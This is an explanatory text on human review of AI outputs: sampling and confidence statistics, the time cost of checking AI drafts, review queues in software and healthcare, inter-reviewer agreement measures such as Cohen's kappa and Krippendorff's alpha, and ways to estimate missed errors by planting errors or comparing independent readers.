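Reviewing a random sample can show how often a model errs for a fraction of the cost of full review, but rare errors require large samples. If a share p of outputs contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. Reviewers who find no errors in n outputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

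A sample of 300 outputs with no errors rules out error rates above about 1%. A model that produces 10,000 outputs a day could still produce up to 100 faulty ones daily. Reviewing the sample would cost $1,200 at the rates above.

The same arithmetic gives the sample needed to see a rare error at all. Suppose an error occurs once in 1,000 outputs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, reviewers need to read about 3,000 outputs, which takes 200 hours and costs $12,000. If they catch only half of the errors they read, they will report one in every 2,000 outputs on average, so they need to read about 6,000. The general formula is:

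sample size ≈ 3 ÷ (prevalence × recall)

When reviewers miss errors, a clean sample is also weaker evidence of a low error rate. A sample of 300 with no reported errors rules out rates above about 1% if reviewers catch every error, but only rates above about 2% if their recall is 50%. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' recall does not know which limit applies.

A sample with only a few errors also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate. Five errors in a random sample of 1,000 give an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%.

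All these figures assume that the sample is random and errors are independent. Reviewers who always read the first outputs of the morning could miss a fault that appears only in the evening clinic. If a bad template puts the same error in every note from one clinic, 300 notes from three clinics carry much less information than 300 unrelated notes. The estimate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

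Sampling risky outputs more heavily often makes sense. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily outputs contain drug doses. Reviewers read all 500, along with a random 500 of the remaining 9,500. They find 20 errors in the outputs with drug doses and 5 in the others. Those 5 errors represent about 95 among the full 9,500, so the estimated total is 115 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 1.15%. The raw rate of 25 in 1,000 is too high because reviewers read a larger share of the risky outputs. The review costs $4,000, instead of $40,000 for reading all 10,000 outputs.

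Even if the reviewers caught every error in the outputs they read, about 90 faulty outputs would still reach people that day. Reviewing a sample does not protect those people, though it can protect others later if someone uses the results to repair the model or stop using it. An organisation can get some immediate protection by holding back a batch until reviewers have checked part of it. But a batch that passes can still contain errors, and a doctor may need the note straight away.

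### When checking cancels the time saved

Organisations often adopt AI to save time, but human review uses up some of the time saved. In GDPval, GPT-5, a model from 2025, took about 4.5 minutes to draft a job that takes 404 minutes by hand. If an expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, the whole job is only 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert had to redo the other 61% from scratch, the job would be only 1.12 times faster. OpenAI announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, which counts only the model's time.

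Lijo also works out how long a person should spend checking a draft. Suppose the draft contains an error with probability q, and finding it takes κ minutes on average. The first few minutes of checking are the most productive. With κ = 5, a person finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. An error takes R minutes to fix if the person finds it, and takes up c minutes of somebody's time later if they don't.

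At the start, each minute of checking has a q ÷ κ chance of finding an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Starting to check is therefore worthwhile only if q is above this threshold:

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The person should continue reviewing until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to this level, which takes κ × ln(q ÷ q†) minutes.

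Checking takes about 12 minutes if the AI errs in 10% of drafts and less than a minute if it errs in 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. In this model of checking, a more accurate AI saves time but does not reduce the errors that get through until it is accurate enough to use unchecked. Easier checking does reduce them, because it lowers κ and therefore the threshold error rate below which checking can stop. By the rule of three, it would take 352 error-free drafts to establish that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%.

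People who trust the AI too much lose time overall, though they look efficient because they spend less time on each draft. Someone who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but lets through ten times as many errors. If we include the time those errors take up later, they lose 33.5 minutes per draft.

The calculation assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that reviewers never raise false alarms and that their attention does not fade. Lijo tested some of its predictions on AI reviewers but not on people. The AI reviewers checked more when told the error rate was higher, but they nearly always checked either every figure or none.

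In an experiment with management consultants, researchers chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without, but their share of correct answers was 60.0%, compared with 84.5%. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point increase in wrong answers and gets about 47 minutes. GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less time than that.

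Review is especially likely to cancel the savings from using AI when the task is short. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Clinicians' replies averaged 55 words in a set of real exchanges. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations from one rural American health system, used nearly all of them as training data, and scored the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

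For each message, a program compared the AI's draft with a clinician's reply and counted how much the clinician would have to add or delete. The best models cut the estimated edits by 25% to 26%. This may overstate the benefit, because a clinician who writes from scratch has nothing to delete. The drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but about 80% of the draft text matched nothing in the clinicians' replies.

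The comparison may also be too harsh. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated saving was only 24%. Clinicians' replies vary so much that a low score does not prove a draft is bad, and a clinician might be happy to send a reply they would have worded differently.

Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft that told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid-reflux drug might require some adjustment in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in about 2% of theirs. To correct a draft like this, the clinician has to think about the case as if there were no draft.

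Seegmiller and colleagues measured edits rather than time, so they did not establish that AI drafts waste doctors' time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, suggests that a message may take longer to edit than to write if 75% of its text needs changing. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when less than 30% needs changing. He also says physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

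Records of actual use suggest a small gain in speed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 healthcare workers in New York used AI drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Turnaround time fell by 6.76%, although handling the messages took slightly more steps. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Without those unneeded drafts, staff would have had less to review.

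### Review queues that outgrow their reviewers

AI can increase the number of outputs much faster than an organisation can train people to check them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula. If programs can do a share m of the checking, and people do not have time for all the rest, then:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

If programs handle a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs then doubles and nobody hires more reviewers, the share falls to 40%. Unless someone deliberately ranks the outputs, the unchecked ones may simply be those that arrived last.

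Software projects provide some of the best evidence because they record who reviewed what. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which someone else traditionally reviews before they take effect. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

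However, developers did not reverse or repair a larger share of changes afterwards. Lighter human review may have been good enough, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. There may also be errors that nobody has noticed yet, because developers reverse a change only after someone finds a problem.

Open-source projects often have even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded human involvement in 84% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies reach opposite conclusions about whether AI-written code takes more effort to review, even when they use the same dataset. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through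 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted one, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. Both people and bots also submitted more pull requests.

At Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, the number of open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in less than three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the project, explains that reviewers used to treat a pull request as evidence of its author's commitment because writing one took real work. Now a short prompt can produce one, and the reviewer may spend more effort on it than its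 author did. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. People who understand the system have to find these faults.

Better AI outputs can make a review queue harder to manage. By mid-2025, about 5% of that year's security reports to curl had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. By April the junk had largely disappeared and the confirmed share had risen to 15% or 16%, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes the project receiving about ten reports a day for several days in October. At the handling times he gave in 2025, a week at that rate would take between 105 and 840 hours of work. The security team had seven members in 2025, and some could spare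 only a few hours a week.

Those handling times may now be too low. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that each issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that does not exist, but has to work out whether an attacker could use a real bug. In November, an Anthropic program that scans open-source software sent curl 45 findings. About a week later, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

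Both projects now limit how many pull requests a contributor can have open at once. curl allows two, and DataFusion allows three for people who cannot approve changes. A hospital cannot cap the number of patient notes this way, so it has to hire more reviewers, leave more notes unchecked or make each check quicker.

DataFusion has had some success in making checks quicker. Lamb asks contributors to explain their changes in their own words and to write tests that a person can follow. One proposal began with more than 1,200 lines of changes. The accepted version had 191, and its effect was much easier to see. People may also check more carefully when checking is quicker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when doing so took less effort.

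## Choosing reviewers and measuring their agreement

If qualified reviewers often disagree about the same AI-written note, an error rate based on one reviewer's labels depends partly on which reviewer was chosen. Organisations therefore need to know whom to hire and when a second reviewer is worth paying for.

### Lay, trained or expert reviewers

Lay reviewers are cheap and can do well when the evidence they are given settles the question. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people rated GPT-4o's answers to legal questions without needing specialised legal knowledge, because they had the official answers and the relevant documents. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Both were among the paper's authors, so they knew the task better than a hired lay reader would.

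Experts are more useful when reviewers need knowledge that the evidence does not supply, such as whether a missing symptom matters. Their expertise has to fit the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, asked 40 people to correct AI answers to general-knowledge questions. Participants with a computing background deleted about a fifth less text than the others. Most of the others had studied humanities, and many of the questions concerned history or art, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the extra deletions were right.

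Relying on people's own account of their expertise is risky. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not and 80.8% for local students. An employer would probably learn more from a short test on outputs with known errors than from a questionnaire. Even real experts can miss a lot. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts had lower recall on AI-written medical answers than students or AI researchers did.

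Training beginners is cheaper than hiring experts for everything. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, reports that beginners' labels vary more than experts' but become more consistent with feedback and worked examples.

Reviewers should be able to decline a case. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged AI answers to questions from medical exam flashcards and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time.

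### One reader or several

An organisation that assigns one reader to each output covers the most outputs for its money but cannot tell how much the labels depend on the reader. A compromise is to have everyone read a small shared set. In Philipp and colleagues' study, all ten physicians judged the same 200 questions, and two judged each of the other 3,600. This took about 9,200 readings, plus some to settle disputes, compared with 38,000 if all ten had judged every question.

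A second reading of an item usually adds more than a third reading. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few people's labels for emotions in conversation predict the labels of a whole panel. The first extra label improved the prediction about three times as much as the second. With a fixed budget, spreading labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on a few.

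Comparing two systems may require more raters when opinions vary widely. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for judging toxic comments rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits. People probably disagree less about factual errors than about emotions or toxicity, so a hospital could not simply adopt a number from either result.

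When two reviewers disagree, a third can settle the case, which is called adjudication. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the physicians' first ratings left 2,770 of 18,000 answers (about 15%) without a majority. Another physician judged these independently and resolved 91.6% of them. Adjudication costs far less than having a third reviewer read everything, but the adjudicator never sees errors that both first reviewers missed.

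Some projects have a second person check every suspected error instead. In *JuICE* (2026), which looks for cultural mistakes in AI answers, one annotator marks the errors and another confirms or rejects them. Two LLM judges also propose errors, which both people then check. It makes sense to use a different person for the second pass, because *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of machine translation, found that people changed their own earlier marks less than other people's. The main benefit of the second pass in that study was finding errors missed the first time.

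Researchers should calculate agreement from the labels reviewers first assign independently, before any discussion. Agreement calculated after discussion measures how well the discussion resolved their differences.

### Whole outputs, sentences or single claims

A single verdict on a whole output is quick and suits a decision about whether to send a letter or hold it back. But two reviewers can reject the same letter for different reasons, and the verdict does not show what needs correcting. Judging each sentence shows which one is wrong, although a sentence may contain several facts. Judging each claim separately gives the reviewer the narrowest question but usually takes the longest. Reviewers who judge by sentence or by claim also need a separate question about what the output leaves out.

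In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) compared two of these approaches. Two legal experts scored 150 AI answers about contracts, first whole and then split by a program into separate claims. Their agreement about correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but their agreement about relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Splitting an answer helps people check facts against a contract, but it doesn't tell them what a client would want to know.

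People agree much less when they have to mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 passages in a set of summaries and another marked 154. Their overlap was 0.199 out of 1 by a strict measure and 0.340 by a lenient one. Some of this disagreement may be about how much text to mark, since one person may highlight a wrong name and another the whole sentence.

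Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking people to rewrite the answer. They took 150 AI answers in Chinese from an existing dataset, in which annotators had highlighted false passages. Four new participants corrected each answer with help from Google or GPT-4o, while the word processor recorded what they deleted. Average agreement about which text was wrong was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. The rewriters unanimously deleted about 157 tokens (characters or pieces of words) per answer, while the highlighters had unanimously marked 30.

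Rewriting may have helped people concentrate, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The people who highlighted text were a different group and could consult only Wikipedia. Someone who deletes a whole sentence to fix one fact removes more text without finding more errors. The agreement figure for highlighting is also suspiciously low, because two people who mark text at random, at the same rate, should agree at least half the time. Rewriting does have a practical advantage, because it produces a usable corrected answer in about four minutes.

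Written severity grades prevent a misspelt street name from counting as much as a wrong dose. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) had seven clinicians use written definitions to give each hallucination a type and a risk level. Annotators for *JuICE* also wrote an explanation of each error, which the second reviewer can assess.

Grades may be unreliable when reviewers have no definitions for them. Philipp and colleagues gave their physicians written criteria for a correct answer, but let them rate questions as easy, medium or hard by impression. The physicians' agreement beyond chance was about 0.6 for correctness and 0.21 for difficulty. Difficulty is also more subjective, so defining the ratings might have closed only part of the gap.

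### Cohen's kappa and the effect of rare errors

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs to which two reviewers give the same label. When errors are rare, this share is high even for poor reviewers, because both of them pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each flagged as many outputs as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

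Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 50, and they share 20 of those flags:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 20 | 30 |
| First reviewer passes | 30 | 920 |

The two reviewers agree on 940 of 1,000 outputs, or 94%. Each flags 5% of the outputs, so by chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, for a total agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

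Now suppose each reviewer flags 500 outputs, including 470 that both flag. They still disagree on 60, so agreement is 94%, but chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.88.

The low kappa in the first case reflects a real problem. The two reviewers flagged 80 outputs between them, but both flagged only 20 of those. Two reviewers who flagged 50 outputs each and never chose the same one would still agree on 90% of all outputs.

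Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how accurate the reviewers are, so a low kappa does not always mean that the reviewers are careless. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs, independently of each other, have a kappa of 0.63 if half the outputs contain an error. If the model improves until only 1% of outputs contain one, their kappa falls to 0.22, although they are as accurate as before. Anyone comparing kappas from different models or different years needs to know how common errors were in each set of outputs.

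The German physicians' ratings show the same effect. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 versus 0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians could agree often just by marking nearly everything wrong.

### Choosing a coefficient and reading it

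Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers who both label every item. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing labels, such as abstentions. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. If reviewers grade severity from 0 to 3 and the researcher squares the differences, a split between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as a split between 2 and 3. For two reviewers with simple labels and none missing, alpha and kappa are usually close, and in the first example above both are 0.37.

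Most other measures suit a particular kind of task. This table draws largely on James's guide:

| Task | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers label every output | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more reviewers, with the same number of labels per output | Fleiss' kappa |
| Two reviewers grade severity | Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses |
| Missing labels, or a varying number of reviewers | Krippendorff's alpha |
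| Reviewers give scores on a continuous scale | Intraclass correlation |
| Reviewers rank outputs from best to worst | Kendall's tau |
| Reviewers mark passages of text | Overlap between the marked passages |
| One label is very common | Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa and the raw counts |

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, so it stays high when nearly all outputs get the same label, which can be useful. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators gave most AI-written texts similar high scores, which made kappa unstable, so the paper relied on AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scores. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every criterion, including one where the annotators gave exactly the same score only 64.3% of the time. But AC1 can hide serious disagreement about rare errors. It is 0.93 for the reviewers who shared 20 of their 50 flags and would still be 0.89 if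 they had shared none.

Any coefficient calculated from a sample needs a confidence interval. When two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 outputs and their kappa is 0.37, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.49. When each flags half the outputs and kappa is 0.88, the interval is only 0.85 to 0.91. If the first pair had read 100 outputs, and each had flagged five with two in common, the interval would run from about zero to nearly 0.8, which is too wide to distinguish poor agreement from good.

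Philipp and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing 200 questions at random from their shared set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficients each time. The intervals for the two Gemma models overlap heavily, at 0.51 to 0.71 and 0.60 to 0.71, so the physicians may not really have agreed more about the larger model. The intervals account for the choice of questions but not the choice of physicians, and ten different physicians might have agreed more or less.

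Fixed thresholds for "good" agreement don't account for any of this, and researchers use different ones. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats a kappa of 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement but notes that many texts argue for 0.80. Others use 0.67. The two imaginary reviewers above would meet the lowest of these thresholds when errors are common and none of them when errors are rare. The level of agreement needed also depends on the purpose. Random disagreement partly averages out when someone compares two models over thousands of outputs, but a patient whose letter is reviewed once depends on that one verdict.

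### How much reviewers of AI outputs agree

Published figures probably make reviewers look more consistent than they are. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 27 reported no agreement figure. The survey classed agreement as high in 20 of the others, medium in 15 and low in only 2. Researchers with poor agreement may have left it out, perhaps because they feared peer reviewers would reject the paper.

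Other details were often missing. Only 22 evaluations described how they assured label quality, and only 8 gave all ten details that the survey covered, such as who the annotators were and what instructions they had. Five did not define hallucination. For the survey itself, one researcher classified each paper and two others rechecked the results, but they did not measure how much they agreed.

Physicians tend to reach moderate agreement. In a study by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612 and a mean alpha of 0.598. They could compare each AI answer with a reference answer, which should have made the task easier.

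Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, such as whether it asked for missing information. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgments were favourable, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Together these figures imply a kappa a little under 0.4.

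Clinicians also differ about what makes one note better than another. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote their own scoring criteria for the same consultations, and researchers used each clinician's criteria to rank ten AI-written notes. The median Kendall's tau between two clinicians' rankings was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the experiment. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 70% to 80% of pairs of notes, compared with 50% by chance.

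Results for lawyers vary more. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three legally trained annotators judged 500 AI answers and reached an alpha of 0.615. At least two of the three chose the same label in 96.0% of cases, but this is weak evidence of agreement because three people choosing between two labels always produce a majority. *Place Matters* (2025) reports similar agreement, with a kappa of 0.66, for labelling invented legal facts, though its annotators may not have been lawyers.

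*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher alpha of 0.87 for licensed Korean lawyers. For each of 44 cases, the lawyers had a list of the issues the court had decided, and marked whether the AI had covered each issue and reached the court's conclusion. A checklist like this leaves less to personal judgment. But the alpha is for a total score out of ten, and half the points depend on whether the AI predicted the court's final order, which is hard to dispute. Agreement on the separate issues could be lower.

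The contract experts' agreement of 0.88 on correctness is less impressive than it looks, because it includes agreement by chance. Enguehard and colleagues say that typically more than 90% of their answers were fully correct. Two people who gave 90% of answers full marks at random would agree more than 80% of the time. Several of the researchers work for Robin AI, a legal AI company, so they have an interest in showing that their method works.

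One of the lowest figures for agreement comes from medical research. In *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, by Work, Bentley and Schlegel, three people checked 72 pieces of data that an AI system had extracted from the abstracts of epidemiology papers. All three could consult the abstract, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.204. They disagreed most about descriptions of the population studied, where one person might require the patients' ages and another might not. They also often disagreed about the type of measure, which should have been simpler.

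The published summary gives neither the raw agreement nor the share of extractions that were correct. If nearly all were correct, the three reviewers could have agreed most of the time and still had a low kappa. The true kappa is also uncertain because there were only 72 items. The result is a good reason not to score an AI system against one person's labels, but it does not show that people are bad at checking extracted data.

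### Why reviewers disagree

The most direct way to find out why reviewers disagree is to ask them about each case, as Work and colleagues did. A reviewer who says "I missed that" made a careless error. If the reviewers followed different rules, the guidelines were unclear. Reviewers who applied the same rule to the same evidence, and still differ after discussing it, genuinely disagree about the case.

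Careless errors are easy to underestimate. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 errors that people had marked in AI-written text and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although some of the rest may reflect different standards. An organisation can find careless errors by showing a reviewer the same output twice, some weeks apart. Borgohain and Mariathas could not do this with HealthBench, but they cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline breast biopsies. The remedies are better working conditions and a second reader. James recommends fair hourly pay, since a flat rate per item rewards speed, and advises against tight deadlines and long sessions without breaks.

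Unclear guidelines need rewriting, because reviewers cannot fix them by reading more carefully. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes an LLM judge that followed a strictly literal rule and reported a hallucination rate for clinical notes 24.8 percentage points higher than human annotators did. For example, it flagged "lisinopril" in a note because the transcript had "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. Two people could easily disagree about such cases if nobody had told them whether synonyms and reasonable medical inferences count as errors.

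A small pilot reveals these questions before they affect thousands of labels. Reviewers label the same few dozen outputs, discuss where they differed, and add rules and examples to the guidelines. They then label a new set to see whether agreement has improved. Few researchers seem to take these steps. Only 7 of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed mention a pilot, and only 6 gave annotators examples.

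Reviewers may also lack information. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. Supplying the missing facts could reduce disagreement, although this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in their disagreement.

Replacing strict or lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement even less. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Most disagreement depended on the particular answer and criterion, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

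Real disagreement is hard to recognise. Even where medicine has no settled answer, physicians disagreed on only 13.4% of cases, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain. Perhaps they agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed more over answers of middling quality, which one doctor may reasonably accept and another reject.

Training will not remove differences in values or professional judgment, and a majority vote only hides them. Researchers can keep every label and report how the reviewers' opinions differed. An organisation that has to act can let one person set the standard, such as the clinician responsible for the patient or the client who will use the contract summary.

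### Why high agreement does not prove accuracy

Reviewers can agree closely because they miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an invented fact and another 100 leave out something important. Two reviewers check that the transcript supports each sentence, but neither looks for omissions. Each flags 95 of the notes with an invented fact, including 93 that both flag. Their kappa is 0.98, but each has found fewer than half of the faulty notes.

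A third reviewer flags 90 of the notes with an invented fact and 60 of those with an omission, or 75% of the faulty notes. This reviewer shares only 86 flags with each of the others, for a kappa of 0.66, so a manager who judged reviewers by agreement alone would retrain or dismiss the best one.

Badly designed work can also raise agreement. James points out that oversimplified guidelines can do this, and so can tight deadlines, because hurried people fall back on the same superficial judgments.

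*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) shows that human reviewers can miss many errors. Its authors rechecked 500 summaries that people had labelled consistent with their sources and found errors in 128. Across the whole collection, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. A language model proposed the additional errors and the authors decided which were real, so they may have accepted some doubtful ones and missed others that the model did not propose.

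## Measuring the errors that reviewers miss

An organisation has to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, because it has no list of the ones they all overlooked. It can put known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewers find, or have two people read the same outputs separately and compare what they find.

### Planting known errors

Suppose a hospital puts 60 notes with one planted error each into a reviewer's normal queue, and the reviewer finds 24 of the errors. The reviewer's recall is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 53%, and halving its width would take about 240 planted errors.

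The hospital can then estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer also reported 30 real errors, the queue probably contained about 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75, about 45 of which the reviewer missed. Replacing 0.4 with the ends of the interval for recall gives totals of 57 and 105.

An overall figure can hide a weakness in finding one type of error. The 24 errors the reviewer caught might consist of 20 out of 30 invented facts and 4 out of 30 omissions. This reviewer would be fairly good at spotting invented facts (67%) but very poor at noticing omissions (13%). The hospital also needs to count how often the reviewer flags error-free notes, because someone who flags every note will find every planted error.

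The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Fox and colleagues had trouble making such errors when they built the pairs of notes for their omission test. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place, so a realistic set of planted omissions should include some that leave a trace of the fact.

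Written rules can prevent the crudest mistakes in planting errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) allows only one planted error per sentence, requires it to be clinically plausible, and excludes changes that leave the meaning intact, such as "unremarkable" for "normal". In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had medical students alter real hospital notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This rule ensures that a careful reader can find the error, but it may also make the test too easy, because a real error may contradict nothing else in the note.

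People who plant errors can also misjudge how serious those errors are. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers added errors to radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant. Radiologists who did not know this graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. An independent expert should therefore grade planted errors before anyone treats a missed error as a dangerous failure.

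Even carefully planted errors tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. The same LLM judge had a paired discrimination of 0.939 on the false statements that Fox and colleagues planted, but only 0.827 on errors from *MEDEC*. Real notes also often contain several errors. A hospital could instead take mistakes that its own model made and reviewers caught, and insert them into similar notes. These errors would look authentic, but they would not include the kinds that nobody has caught.

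A planted error must never reach a patient or client. It is safest to plant errors only in copies inside the review system, with a hidden label that the software checks before it releases anything. When the reviewer submits a verdict, the software should reveal the planted error, discard the copy and restore the original. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, though not where, and that they must submit a verdict before they act on anything they find. Otherwise, a doctor could phone a patient about an allergy that does not exist. If a doctor needs a note immediately, the hospital can run the test later, using an old note.

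### Comparing two independent readers

A hospital can also estimate missed errors without planting any. Suppose two people read the same outputs separately. Each finds 50 real errors, and 20 of these are the same:

| | Second reader found it | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader found it | 20 | 30 |
| First reader missed it | 30 | Unknown |

The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 50 errors, or 40%. If that reader found 40% of all the errors too, there must be 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125 in total. As a formula:

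estimated total = errors the first reader found × errors the second reader found ÷ errors both found

This gives 50 × 50 ÷ 20 = 125. The readers found 80 different errors between them, so neither found the other 45. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked animals in a second catch.

In this example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 90 to 160. The estimate depends heavily on how many errors both readers found. If they had shared only 10, it would have been 250. Someone also has to confirm that the errors are real. If each reader raised 10 extra false alarms and none coincided, the estimate would rise from 125 to 180.

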